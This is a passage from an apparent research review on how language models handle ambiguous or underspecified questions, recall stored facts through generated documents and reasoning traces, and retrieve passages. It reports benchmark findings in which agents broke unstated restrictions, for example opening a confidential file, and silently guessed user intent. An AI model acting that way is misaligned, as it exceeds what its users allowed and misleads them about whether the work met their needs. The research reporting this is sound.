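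The statements also made more sense to people than those from self-talk. Two experts rated statements that had changed T5's answer, without being told whether the change was right or wrong. They found 83% factually correct. They said 93% of the statements that had corrected an answer were helpful, against 40% in the self-talk study, though the tests and raters differed. Among the statements that had made T5's answer wrong and that the experts judged harmful, 86% were false, so wrong facts were a major cause of the broken answers.

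Reasoning models now write intermediate facts like these in their reasoning traces without special openings or examples. This doesn't help when only the user can clarify what a question means or supply missing details.

### Unclear questions and missing details

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request has several possible meanings, like the question about Annie. An underspecified request has a clear meaning but leaves out something needed to answer it. For example, the answer to "How much of this medicine should I take?" may depend on the person's weight. Ambiguity is easier to notice because the competing meanings are in the wording, while a missing detail is not. A model can assume a typical value for the missing detail and answer confidently. Other researchers use "underspecified" for both kinds of request.

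Ambiguity is common in ordinary questions. In a sample of 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a test built from real search queries, 575 were ambiguous, with an average of 4.3 meanings each. A system can respond to an ambiguous question by answering every meaning, rewording it, guessing, or asking the user.

*Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-3 and retrieval to answer every meaning of an ambiguous question. For "What country has the most medals in Olympic history?", the system first searches Wikipedia. GPT-3 reads the best passages and writes more specific questions with their answers, for example about gold medals or the Winter Games. The system repeats the search for each new question, which produces a tree of increasingly specific questions. A separate check removes branches that have drifted from the original question. If that question asks who will host the 2022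 World Cup, for instance, the check should remove "Who hosted the World Cup 2018?". Finally, GPT-3 writes one long answer that covers the remaining branches.

The main score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the short answers within the long answer match the reference answers for each meaning. GPT-3 scored 24.2 without the method, 31.1 when it read passages and listed the meanings once, and 33.7 with the full tree and the check. Without the search, listing the meanings scored only 25.6, so most of the gain came from retrieved facts. Accuracy was 40.9 for all the short answers and 59.3 for those left after the check removed about two-thirds of the specific questions. The full process takes up to 20 model calls per question, and its long answers still missed or got wrong much of what they should have covered.

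Listing the possible answers works when reading a few extra sentences takes the user little effort. It is less useful when the answers vary continuously, as with a dose that depends on body weight. It also doesn't work for an agent that has to send one email or delete one file, because the agent can't act on every possible meaning at once.

A system can rewrite an unclear question as a complete one before answering it. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs GPT-5.1 to do this by naming the people, places and objects involved, avoiding words like "this" and "here", and keeping the original scope. Unlike dynamic templating, this adds information, so the result depends on where the information comes from. Rewording is safe when the information comes from earlier in the conversation, but when the model has to make it up, a guess becomes part of the question, and the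 model that answers has no sign that anything was unclear. One of the prompt's rules refers to details implied by the question "or answer", which suggests that GPT-5.1 could see the correct answer. In that case, the rewritten questions are closer to oracle context than to what a deployed system could produce.

### What a wrong guess costs

Models usually guess what an ambiguous question means instead of asking the user. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave the 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, but many also labelled a large share of clear questions ambiguous. When given only the question, the models answered directly in nearly every case, and even those that asked most often requested clarification for only about 5% of ambiguous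 questions.

Retrieved passages raised the models' average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but made their already rare clarifying questions even rarer. Passages that support one meaning of an ambiguous question may make it look clear. The models were from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may ask more often.

Research agents search the web in many steps and write long reports, so a guess about what the user meant can shape the whole investigation. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied the logs of three junior researchers who had used such an agent for two weeks. In 176 cases, the user's final question contained information missing from the first version. This information included the scope (such as a period or a population) in 45% of cases, the precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer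 in 33%. The team then removed the same kinds of information from test questions, for example by changing "NSAIDs" to "pain relievers".

Three agents answered both versions, and a judge model scored every answer against the original question. Removing the scope or the technical terms lowered the scores significantly for most agents and tests, while removing preferences did less harm. The citations were about as accurate as before. For the two agents that cite their sources, the share of cited documents that supported the text changed by −2.9 to +4.7 points, and no change was statistically significant. The reports were well sourced but answered a somewhat different question, so a user who only checks the citations wouldn't notice the problem.

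In most cases the agents gave no sign that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of four comparisons, those answers lost more quality than answers that stated no assumption. Stating the assumption may not have caused the larger loss because, as Wen and colleagues point out, agents may notice the gap mainly when it is large, and a large gap is harder to fill correctly by guessing. Still, the results show that stating an assumption doesn't make up for the missing information.

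Unclear requests do more harm when agents act on them. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or writing a sales report, and made six incomplete versions of each, leaving the goal, the inputs or the restrictions either ambiguous or unstated. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, attempted every version with four different harnesses (the software that runs a model in a loop with its tools), for 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and respected its restrictions, including any that the request left out. All figures are percentages of runs.

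| What the request left open | Finished the task | Respected the restrictions | Both | Both, estimated with answers to the agent's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Goal unstated | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Inputs ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Inputs unstated | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
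| Restrictions unstated | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the goal was unclear, agents mostly left the work undone. Ambiguous inputs also raised average token use to 181,000, compared with 107,000 for the complete request. The damage was least visible when restrictions were left unstated, because agents finished as many tasks as with the full request but broke a rule in every finished run. The resulting score of zero is harsh, since an agent can hardly obey a rule that nobody has told it. But it matches a real situation in which an employer sees a finished task and might only later discover that the agent had opened a confidential file.

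### Asking the user

Asking a question costs the user time, so it pays only when a wrong guess would cost more. If a model would guess correctly with probability $g$, a wrong guess costs $L$, and a question that settles the matter costs $c$, then asking is worthwhile when

$$(1 - g)\,L > c$$

A question about which customer records to delete almost certainly passes this test, but one about a chart's colour may not.

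In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much lost performance agents can recover by asking for missing details. They removed one or two details from tasks that agents could normally complete, then gave the agents a tool for asking a simulated user that had the original request and would supply those details. The table shows results on 100 tasks that involve choosing and using software tools. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

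| Model | Full request | Details removed | Details removed, agent can ask | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Asking the simulated user for clarification recovered between 43% and 67% of the loss, depending on the model. The design exaggerates both the loss and the recovery compared with everyday use. The researchers picked tasks that the models could solve with the full request, and in half of the incomplete versions, agents always failed without the missing detail. The simulated user also had the exact information and always replied.

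Models that asked more often did not necessarily ask better questions. GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every run but gained the least per question on these tasks, and a judge model classified 38% of its runs with questions as asking too much. The prompt's wording also affected how many questions a model asked and how much it gained from them. When the prompt described the user as waiting to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions over 300 runs. When the prompt described a busy executive, it asked 124 and still kept about two-thirds of the improvement in partial scores.

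On software repairs the models differed more. GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91% when it could ask, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and gained nothing. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 real software problems to remove important details and found similar differences. When the instructions required the models to ask, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The better models searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't show, such as how the program was supposed to behave.

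Without instructions to ask questions, the models almost never did. The researchers then mixed complete and shortened descriptions and told the models, with varying emphasis, that they could ask questions. With the strongest wording, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions on 3% of the complete descriptions and failed to ask on 18% of the shortened ones. With neutral wording, it failed to ask on 44% of the shortened ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording, and Llama 3.1 asked on nearly all descriptions, including 93% of the complete ones. Prompting can make a model ask more questions, but it didn't make most of these models ask them when they were needed.

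The last column of the *AM-Bench* table shows the same limit. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering agents' questions by taking the runs in which an agent asked and replacing each result with the same agent's result on the complete request. This assumes perfect answers, so the estimate is generous. Success nearly triples when the goal is unstated, from 12.5% to 36.6%, but rises only about 3 points when restrictions are unclear or unstated, because agents seldom asked about restrictions. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. With the NullClaw harness, they asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5–10.7% for the other three harnesses.

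One response is to train models to choose better questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) does this for image generation, valuing each question by its expected effect on the final result and limiting how much the model can ask. For example, a request for a picture of a family having breakfast leaves most of the scene open, and the model can ask about only some of it. During training, a simulated user has a detailed description of the intended picture and reveals parts of it only in reply to questions. Models trained this way asked substantially better questions, and the improvement carried over to human users.

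## Can a model's own text replace retrieved documents?

A model's own text can replace retrieved documents when the needed facts are already in its weights. In 2022, a large model that wrote a background passage before answering did about as well on one question set as a model reading Wikipedia, and better on two others. The passage must have helped the model recall facts it couldn't produce when answering directly. Experiments from 2026 with reasoning models show how such text helps and when it misleads.

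### Generating a document, then reading it

Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate Rather than Retrieve*, called their method GenRead, for generate-then-read. Earlier work had used generated text mainly to improve search queries, but GenRead skips the search. The model was InstructGPT, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. There are two steps:

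1. **Generate.** The model receives the question with an instruction such as "Generate a background document from Wikipedia to answer the given question" and writes a short passage.
2. **Read.** The model receives the passage and the question, with an instruction to answer from the passage.

If $q$ is the question, $a$ an answer and $d_i$ a document the model might write, then

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_i p(a \mid d_i, q)\, p(d_i \mid q)$$

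Each possible document contributes to the answer in proportion to the probability that the model writes it. Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so GenRead keeps a single document $\hat{d}$, ideally the most probable one, and picks the answer that is most probable given that document:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \; p(a \mid \hat{d}, q)$$

The factor $p(\hat{d} \mid q)$ drops out because it is the same for every answer. In the experiments without training examples, the program built $\hat{d}$ by taking the most probable token at each step, which doesn't guarantee the most probable document overall.

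If a model's probabilities were fully consistent, the sum would equal the probability the model assigns to the answer without a document, and writing a document first would gain nothing on average. The gains show that the probabilities aren't consistent. Yu and colleagues argue that the gains arise because writing a document is close to the task the model trained on, so it draws on more of the knowledge in the weights than answering directly does.

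The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched an accepted answer. Natural Questions contains real Google searches, TriviaQA contains quiz questions, and WebQ contains questions from Google's suggestion feature.

| Text in front of the question | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | 57.5 | 18.6 |
| Document the model generated | 28.0 | 59.0 | 24.6 |
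| Wikipedia, Dense Passage Retrieval | 29.1 | 53.8 | 20.2 |
| Wikipedia, keyword search | 19.7 | 52.2 | 15.8 |
| Google search | 28.8 | 58.8 | 20.4 |

Dense Passage Retrieval was a strong baseline because it had been trained on these three question sets. Even so, its passages lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model could already answer most questions without them.

These runs used only one document per question, which favours generation. The top generated document contained a correct answer for 65% of TriviaQA questions, compared with 53% for the top passage from Dense Passage Retrieval. On Natural Questions, the retriever led by 45% to 40%. With 20 documents per question, that gap widened to 80% against 71%, because search keeps returning new passages while generated documents tend to repeat the same content.

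When a generated document contains the answer, it is also easier to use than a retrieved one that contains it. For "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", the retriever found a passage about festivals that mentions the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia, while the generated document began by stating that Zeus was the patron god of Olympia. When both kinds of text contained the answer, a reader model trained on such questions answered correctly more often with the generated one.

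### Getting varied documents

Asking the model for ten documents instead of one doesn't help much if all ten make the same points. When InstructGPT wrote ten documents about what type of music Mozart composed, nine mentioned chamber music, and none of the other accepted answers was credited to them. Yu and colleagues tackled this by changing the examples in the prompt:

1. They collected one document for each question in the training set.
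2. They had GPT-3 turn each question and its document into a list of 12,288 numbers, and a standard algorithm sorted these into as many clusters as they wanted documents.
3. For each cluster, they drew five question-document pairs, placed them in the prompt as examples, and had the model write one document for the new question.

Each document therefore follows a different set of examples. With ten documents per question and a trained reader of 3 billion parameters, average accuracy over the three question sets was 57.1%, compared with 54.9% when the model sampled ten documents from one prompt. Examples drawn at random from the whole training set gave about 56.1%, so the clusters account for only about half of this gain.

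The same reader scored 55.7% with ten passages from Dense Passage Retrieval and 56.2% with Google results, so generation was slightly ahead on average. Combining generated and retrieved documents did better than either. The researchers estimate that writing ten documents takes about 3,000 times as much computation as searching for them. Search also requires a model to process all of Wikipedia once beforehand, but after about 2,500 questions it takes less computation in total than generation.

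### Why it worked after the 2020 attempt had failed

In 2020, Petroni and colleagues used a generator that was more than a hundred times smaller than InstructGPT, had trained on news, and received only the question. Any of these differences could explain the change, but the evidence is strongest for size. Yu and colleagues generated documents with four versions of InstructGPT, ranging from 150 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on TriviaQA and WebQ rose with each increase in size, and only the largest version beat retrieval.

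The 1.3-billion-parameter version was about the size of the 2020 generator. It was explicitly instructed to write background but still didn't match retrieval, so an instruction alone wasn't enough. The 2020 comparison was slightly different because it compared generated text with no text. But the result agrees with the study of generated knowledge statements, where statements from models with 1.3 billion parameters or fewer gave no significant gain.

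The wording of the prompt still affects the results. Yu and colleagues asked 30 computer science students to write prompts for generating documents. Even among the ten best prompts, scores on a validation set ranged from 59.5 to 66.0.

Generated text can still mislead the reader model. When asked who died in the first episode of *Stranger Things*, InstructGPT wrote that a monster kills Will Byers, who in fact survives, and the reader model answered "Will". As in the 2020 results, a passage without the right answer can hurt, so a larger generator probably does better mainly because it writes the right answer more often.

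### Reasoning traces as generated documents

A reasoning trace serves the same purpose, except that the model determines what goes into it. It requires no separate generation step, and it often contains planning and revisions of earlier steps as well as facts.

Several models let the user switch reasoning on or off. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how this works in the open Qwen3 models. With reasoning off, the software inserts an empty reasoning block after the question, so the model goes straight to its answer. Both modes use the same weights, so comparing them isolates the effect of the generated text.

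Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, used the switch on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of hard factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which asks things like who wrote a given book. Most need a single fact and no derivation. The researchers sampled 100 answers per question in each mode and computed pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is right. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are right,

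$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If a model answers correctly in two of 100 tries, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers drawn from those tries is correct (pass@k) is 2% at $k=1$ and about 75% at $k=50$. The advantage from reasoning persisted and often widened as $k$ grew. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled pass@k for Qwen3-32B at some values of $k$. The advantage should have shrunk if reasoning only made likely answers more likely, so reasoning led the model to correct answers that it almost never gave otherwise.

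The gain doesn't seem to come from breaking questions into steps. Questions labelled as needing reasoning or several steps gained no more than the simple ones, although there were only about 100 of them, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found the same benefit in other models. Reasoning raised the score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, from 45.2% to 60.1% on TriviaQA and from 24.6% to 30.7% on Natural Questions. Adding the words "think step-by-step" raised each score by about another point, but lowered scores on competition mathematics for three of the four models tested. Ma and Hewitt infer that training on mathematics and code had already taught the models to reason well in those areas, but not to search their own memory.

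Training GPT-OSS-20B with rewards for correct answers to trivia questions raised its TriviaQA score to 70.0%. Its reasoning traces grew only slightly, from an average of 94 tokens to 107, and the researchers couldn't identify a consistent improvement in the reasoning. The trained model often just wrote the right answer earlier in the trace.

### Extra computation

The trace might help because of its content or just because of its length. The network computes internal values at each token in the context and can use them at later tokens. The model therefore does more computation before it answers when the input is longer, whatever the words are.

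Gekhman and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps even without its content by replacing each trace from Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on single answers rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% with the filler on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less. Both the short and full-length fillers ran in reasoning mode, so the gap between them comes from length rather than the mode itself.

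On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of adding filler rose until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens.

Other researchers have found the same pattern on different tasks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which 300 tokens of counting nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts, from 18% to 34%. The paper also found that gains from filler level off and then reverse when the filler gets very long. But *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that extra computation may not explain the whole gain, because filler tokens also change the positions of the other tokens and how the model attends to them. The best filler differed between models, which would be surprising if only the amount of computation mattered.

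### Recalled facts

Filler never did as well as real reasoning across the whole range of $k$, so content must matter too. The traces for these simple questions contained few logical steps and consisted mostly of candidate answers, plans for searches the model couldn't run, and related facts. Gekhman and colleagues call the benefit of stating related facts "factual priming", after the idea in psychology that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to recall.

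To isolate it, they had another model extract the facts from each trace. They removed facts that only repeated the question or that revealed either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. They then switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt as context, as in generate-then-read but with the answer removed from the document.

The short list of facts recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. It also did much better than a control of about the same length that repeated "There is no factual information in the context," so length can't explain the difference. Inserting the facts as the reasoning trace itself worked even better, and on EntityQuestions it matched full reasoning with far fewer tokens.

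In *Thinking to recall*, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without reasoning, it answered "Jitari Malla". Its reasoning trace listed the kings in order, and when it was given that list without the tenth name as context, it correctly answered Birendra. When it was given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. In a Google Research post about the study, Gekhman and Herzig (2026) describe the first nine names as a "semantic warm-up" for the tenth.

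Gekhman and colleagues conclude that priming by recalled facts drives most of the benefit of reasoning. The pass@k curves fit this conclusion, but the accuracy of single answers fits it less clearly. With ordinary reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 27.9% of a slightly reduced set of SimpleQA-Verified questions, close to the 26.2% it got with filler alone. For a user who asks once, extra computation may account for more of the gain than recalled facts do.

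In *From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model received a question with a few retrieved facts that didn't include the answer, and wrote additional facts to fill the gap. A frozen copy of the original model then answered the question, so any improvement had to come from the added facts. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of questions that require combining several facts rose from 24.4% to 31.3%.

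However, the writer was trained with a reward for the frozen model's correct answers, and that reward also favors a "fact" that simply states the answer. On four question sets not used in the writer's training, accuracy rose from 27.6% to 33.9%, but an existing method that has a model recite relevant knowledge before answering reached 38.2% without any special training. The result supports writing out facts more than it supports this way of producing them.

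### False facts in the trace

Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check every fact in the traces, then compared traces whose facts were all correct with those that had at least one false fact.

| Question set | Right answers, all facts correct | Right answers, at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

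Harder questions probably cause both more false facts and more wrong answers, so these gaps overstate how much false facts reduce accuracy. The researchers therefore compared traces with and without false facts for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy with false facts against accuracy without them and fitted a line. If false facts had no effect, the line would pass through the origin with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86.

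This suggests that false facts do harm, but less than the table implies. It isn't conclusive, because the accuracy of the clean traces can be based on as few as ten samples, and random error in that accuracy also flattens a fitted line. A trace may also contain a false fact because it was already going wrong.

Choosing better traces raised accuracy in a simulation. On SimpleQA-Verified, accuracy was 27.9% for all traces, 30.2% for traces that recalled any facts, and 31.3% for traces whose recalled facts were all correct. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 56.9%, 58.4% and 59.8%. Selecting traces whose facts are all correct relies on a checker with web search, and a system that has one could look up the question instead. The result is more useful for training, where developers could reward traces for stating correct facts.

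Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3 models of five sizes on TriviaQA with reasoning off and on, and counted how often reasoning changed an answer for better or worse. Their counts give the following rates.

| Model size (parameters) | Right without reasoning | Repair rate | Break rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 25% | 16% | 22% | 43% |
| 4 billion | 40% | 20% | 15% | 58% |
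| 8 billion | 52% | 25% | 14% | 63% |
| 14 billion | 59% | 26% | 11% | 69% |
| 32 billion | 61% | 26% | 10% | 72% |

Larger models corrected a larger share of their wrong answers and changed a smaller share of their right answers to wrong ones, presumably because they write better background. But they had fewer wrong answers to correct, so the overall gain shrank from 6.9 points for the smallest model to about 4 for the three largest. Some of the changes in both directions may be due to chance differences between two runs.

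When Wang and colleagues read the reasoning traces that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, they often found phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure". Further reasoning in such cases adds no evidence and gives the model more chances to reach a wrong answer. To address this, they use a training method that scores reasoned answers against direct answers to the same question. Ordinary training compares reasoned answers only with one another, so it can reward the best of several traces even when all of them do worse than answering directly.

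Training can also teach a model the false statements in its own reasoning traces, because developers usually reward the whole output when the final answer is correct. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, describe a trace in which the model places Mount Everest in Arizona, retracts the claim, and still earns the full reward for naming the right mountain. In six open models, 27% to 55% of the sentences in reasoning traces contained a false claim.

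The researchers turned the false facts into multiple-choice questions and tracked how often the model chose them during training. The rate rose by an average of 4.8 points for false facts from rewarded traces, compared with 0.2 points for those from questions outside the training set. The model retained facts it had retracted just as strongly as the others. Choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, so the effect on ordinary answers may be smaller.

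*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 312 papers and reports and found no matched comparison showing that a particular change improved reasoning but reduced factual reliability. The existing evidence therefore does not establish that better reasoning necessarily makes models less factual.

### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Generated text can only help with recall if models store facts that they fail to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often that happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They tested each fact in two ways:

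- **Stored:** the model sees the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact and must complete the sentence or answer a question about it, with reasoning off. Passing either task is enough.
- **Known:** the model must answer four questions without that text. Two ask for the fact in its original direction and two in reverse, such as which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club, when the article is about Oasis.

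A model passed a task if more than half of its gradable answers in eight attempts were right. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They couldn't recall 26–34% of the facts without reasoning, and still missed 11–12% with it. In the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but not directly known.

The gap between stored and known facts is partly due to the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success but as known only if the model passes all four questions. The test for storage is also a case of context expansion, because a passage that doesn't contain the answer helps the model recall it, much as the names of the first nine kings of Nepal helped it recall the tenth.

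Multiple-choice results support the idea that the facts are stored but hard to recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. Reverse questions were no harder when the models only had to pick the answer from a list, so the models evidently stored the link in both directions.

Reasoning also made the models' answers more consistent across attempts. If it worked by producing a wider spread of guesses, the answers should have varied more.

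### Facts the model never learned

When a fact was not stored, reasoning recovered it far less often, in 5–20% of cases. Even then, the model may have worked the fact out from others that it did store, guessed it, or stored it in a form that the test missed. A model can derive new conclusions from known facts by generating text, but it can rarely derive a band's first venue or a person's year of birth.

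Ma and Hewitt's results show the same limit. Reasoning raised the TriviaQA score of the smallest model they tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters, only from 11.8% to 12.7%. Their training for better recall raised GPT-OSS-20B's score by ten points on TriviaQA, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on the much harder SimpleQA, a change that was not statistically significant. A model of that size has probably never stored most of the facts SimpleQA tests.

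Generated text is also tied to the date of the model's training. With a trained reader, GenRead scored 45.6% on Natural Questions against 50.1% for retrieval, and Yu and colleagues traced much of the gap to questions whose answers change over time. In some of these cases the generated text was more current than the answer key. For the person with the most Instagram followers, it gave Cristiano Ronaldo, while the answer key, from a few years earlier, had Selena Gomez. For questions about events after InstructGPT's training, the generated text would be outdated.

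*IdeaScientist*, a 2026 system for proposing research ideas, included a small test that asked five models what ten papers published in 2026 contained, giving them only the titles and no access to search. In 50 attempts, no model identified or described any of the papers as known work.

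## What must retrieval deliver before it helps?

Retrieval can help only if the right text reaches the model. A typical system splits documents into passages, searches them, sometimes merges and re-sorts the results, and puts the top-ranked passages in the prompt. Any of these steps can lose the answer. If the answer does reach the prompt, the surrounding text must still make clear that it is the answer, and the model must be able to use it.

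### Splitting documents into passages

A long document covers too many subjects to match one question well, so developers cut documents into short passages in advance. In *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) used passages of at most 100 tokens and avoided splitting sentences. A row of figures in a table means little without its headings. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) therefore kept a table whole when it fit in one passage, and otherwise repeated the column headings in each piece.

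Splitting a document in the wrong place can separate the answer from the words that explain it. In *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026) give the example "Who won the most MVP awards in the NBA?" One relevant passage contained the words "the award a record six times" but not the player's name, which probably came just before the split. The model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without the passage but answered incorrectly when given it.

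### Scoring passages by their words

BM25, a long-established keyword method, adds up a contribution from each word $t$ in the question $q$ to score a passage $d$. In the version that Shen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Strong Zero-Shot Retriever*, use,

$$\text{score}(d,q) = \sum_{t \in q} \text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{\text{TF}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\text{TF}(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{\text{len}(d)}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}, \qquad \text{IDF}(t) = \log\frac{N - n(t) + 0.5}{n(t) + 0.5}$$

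$N$ is the number of passages in the collection and $n(t)$ is the number of those that contain the word $t$, so rare words have a high IDF. $\text{TF}(t,d)$ is how often the word occurs in the passage $d$, $\text{len}(d)$ is the passage's length and $\text{avgdl}$ is the average passage length. The constant $k_1$ controls how quickly repeated mentions stop adding to the score, and $b$ controls the penalty for long passages. Shen and colleagues use their search toolkit's defaults, $k_1 = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$.

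The real search query "who sings monk theme song" is about the television series *Monk*. In a hypothetical collection of a million passages, the top two candidates are both of average length. One says that the Monk theme song is "It's a Jungle Out There" by Randy Newman. The other describes a monk who sings in a monastery choir. In passages of this length, one mention of a word adds 1.00 times the word's IDF to the score, two mentions add 1.31 times and three add 1.46 times. The counts below are invented for illustration.

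| Word | Passages containing it | IDF | Mentions in theme passage | Mentions in choir passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| who | 500,000 | 0.00 | 0 | 1 |
| sings | 5,000 | 5.29 | 0 | 2 |
| monk | 1,000 | 6.91 | 2 | 3 |
| theme | 10,000 | 4.60 | 1 | 0 |
| song | 20,000 | 3.89 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | **17.5** | **20.9** |

BM25 scores the choir passage higher than the theme passage. In its plainest form, BM25 matches only identical words, so the theme passage gets no score for answering "who sings" with "by Randy Newman". BM25 also adjusts for length, so a single mention of a query word would count 0.84 times its IDF in a passage twice as long as the average, instead of 1.00 times in one of average length.

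### Scoring passages by their meaning

Dense retrieval compares meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and gives texts with similar content similar vectors. The system computes the passage vectors in advance, computes the question's vector when the question arrives, and ranks the passages by

$$s(q,d) = \mathbf{q}^{\top}\mathbf{d}$$

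Dense Passage Retrieval, the search method in several of the experiments described earlier, scores a passage by the dot product of the question's vector and the passage's vector. The dot product multiplies the numbers in the same position and adds up the results. This method can match "sings" to a passage that never uses the word. But one vector has to represent the whole passage, so a single name or date may have little effect on it.

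*Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (Pandey, 2026) compared BM25 and dense retrieval on a collection covering about 2% of English Wikipedia. For 500 questions from Natural Questions, BM25 placed a passage containing the answer among its top five results 15.8% of the time, and dense retrieval did so 28.2% of the time. The collection contained the answer's words somewhere for about three-quarters of the study's questions, so both methods missed many answers that were in the collection. Dense retrieval took about 230 milliseconds per question, compared with 3.5 for BM25.

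### Merging and re-sorting the results

Since the two methods miss different things, many systems run both and merge the lists. Reciprocal rank fusion gives each passage a score based on its rank $r_i(d)$ in each list:

$$\text{score}(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{k + r_i(d)}$$

With the usual $k = 60$, a passage that ranks first in one list but is missing from the other scores 1/61 (0.0164), slightly less than a passage that ranks 60th in both, which scores 2/120 (0.0167). Merging therefore favours passages that both methods rank moderately well, and it can push down an answer that only one method retrieved. In Pandey's test on Natural Questions, the merged list had the answer in its top five 24.8% of the time, less often than dense retrieval alone.

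A reranker is a model that reads the question and a passage together and scores how well they fit. This takes too long for a whole collection, so systems apply it only to the best results from a faster search. Tian and colleagues measured the effect on 3,610 Natural Questions, giving Llama 3 8B the top two passages for each. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. BM25 alone gave 0.328. Reranking its top 100 passages raised the score to 0.402, but dense retrieval without reranking reached 0.480. A reranker can't recover a passage that the first search left out of the top 100.

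### Using generated text as a search query

A model can also write a passage that answers the question, which the system then uses as the search query. Unlike in generate-then-read, the reader model receives only the real passages that the search returns. Invented details in the generated passage can't reach the reader directly, but they can still lead the search to the wrong passages.

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced a version called HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings:

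1. InstructGPT writes $N$ passages that answer the question $q$.
2. An embedding model $f$ turns each generated passage $\hat{d}_k$ into a vector, and the system averages these with the question's own vector:

$$\hat{\mathbf{v}} = \frac{f(q) + f(\hat{d}_1) + \dots + f(\hat{d}_N)}{N+1}$$

3. The search returns the real passages whose vectors are closest to the average.

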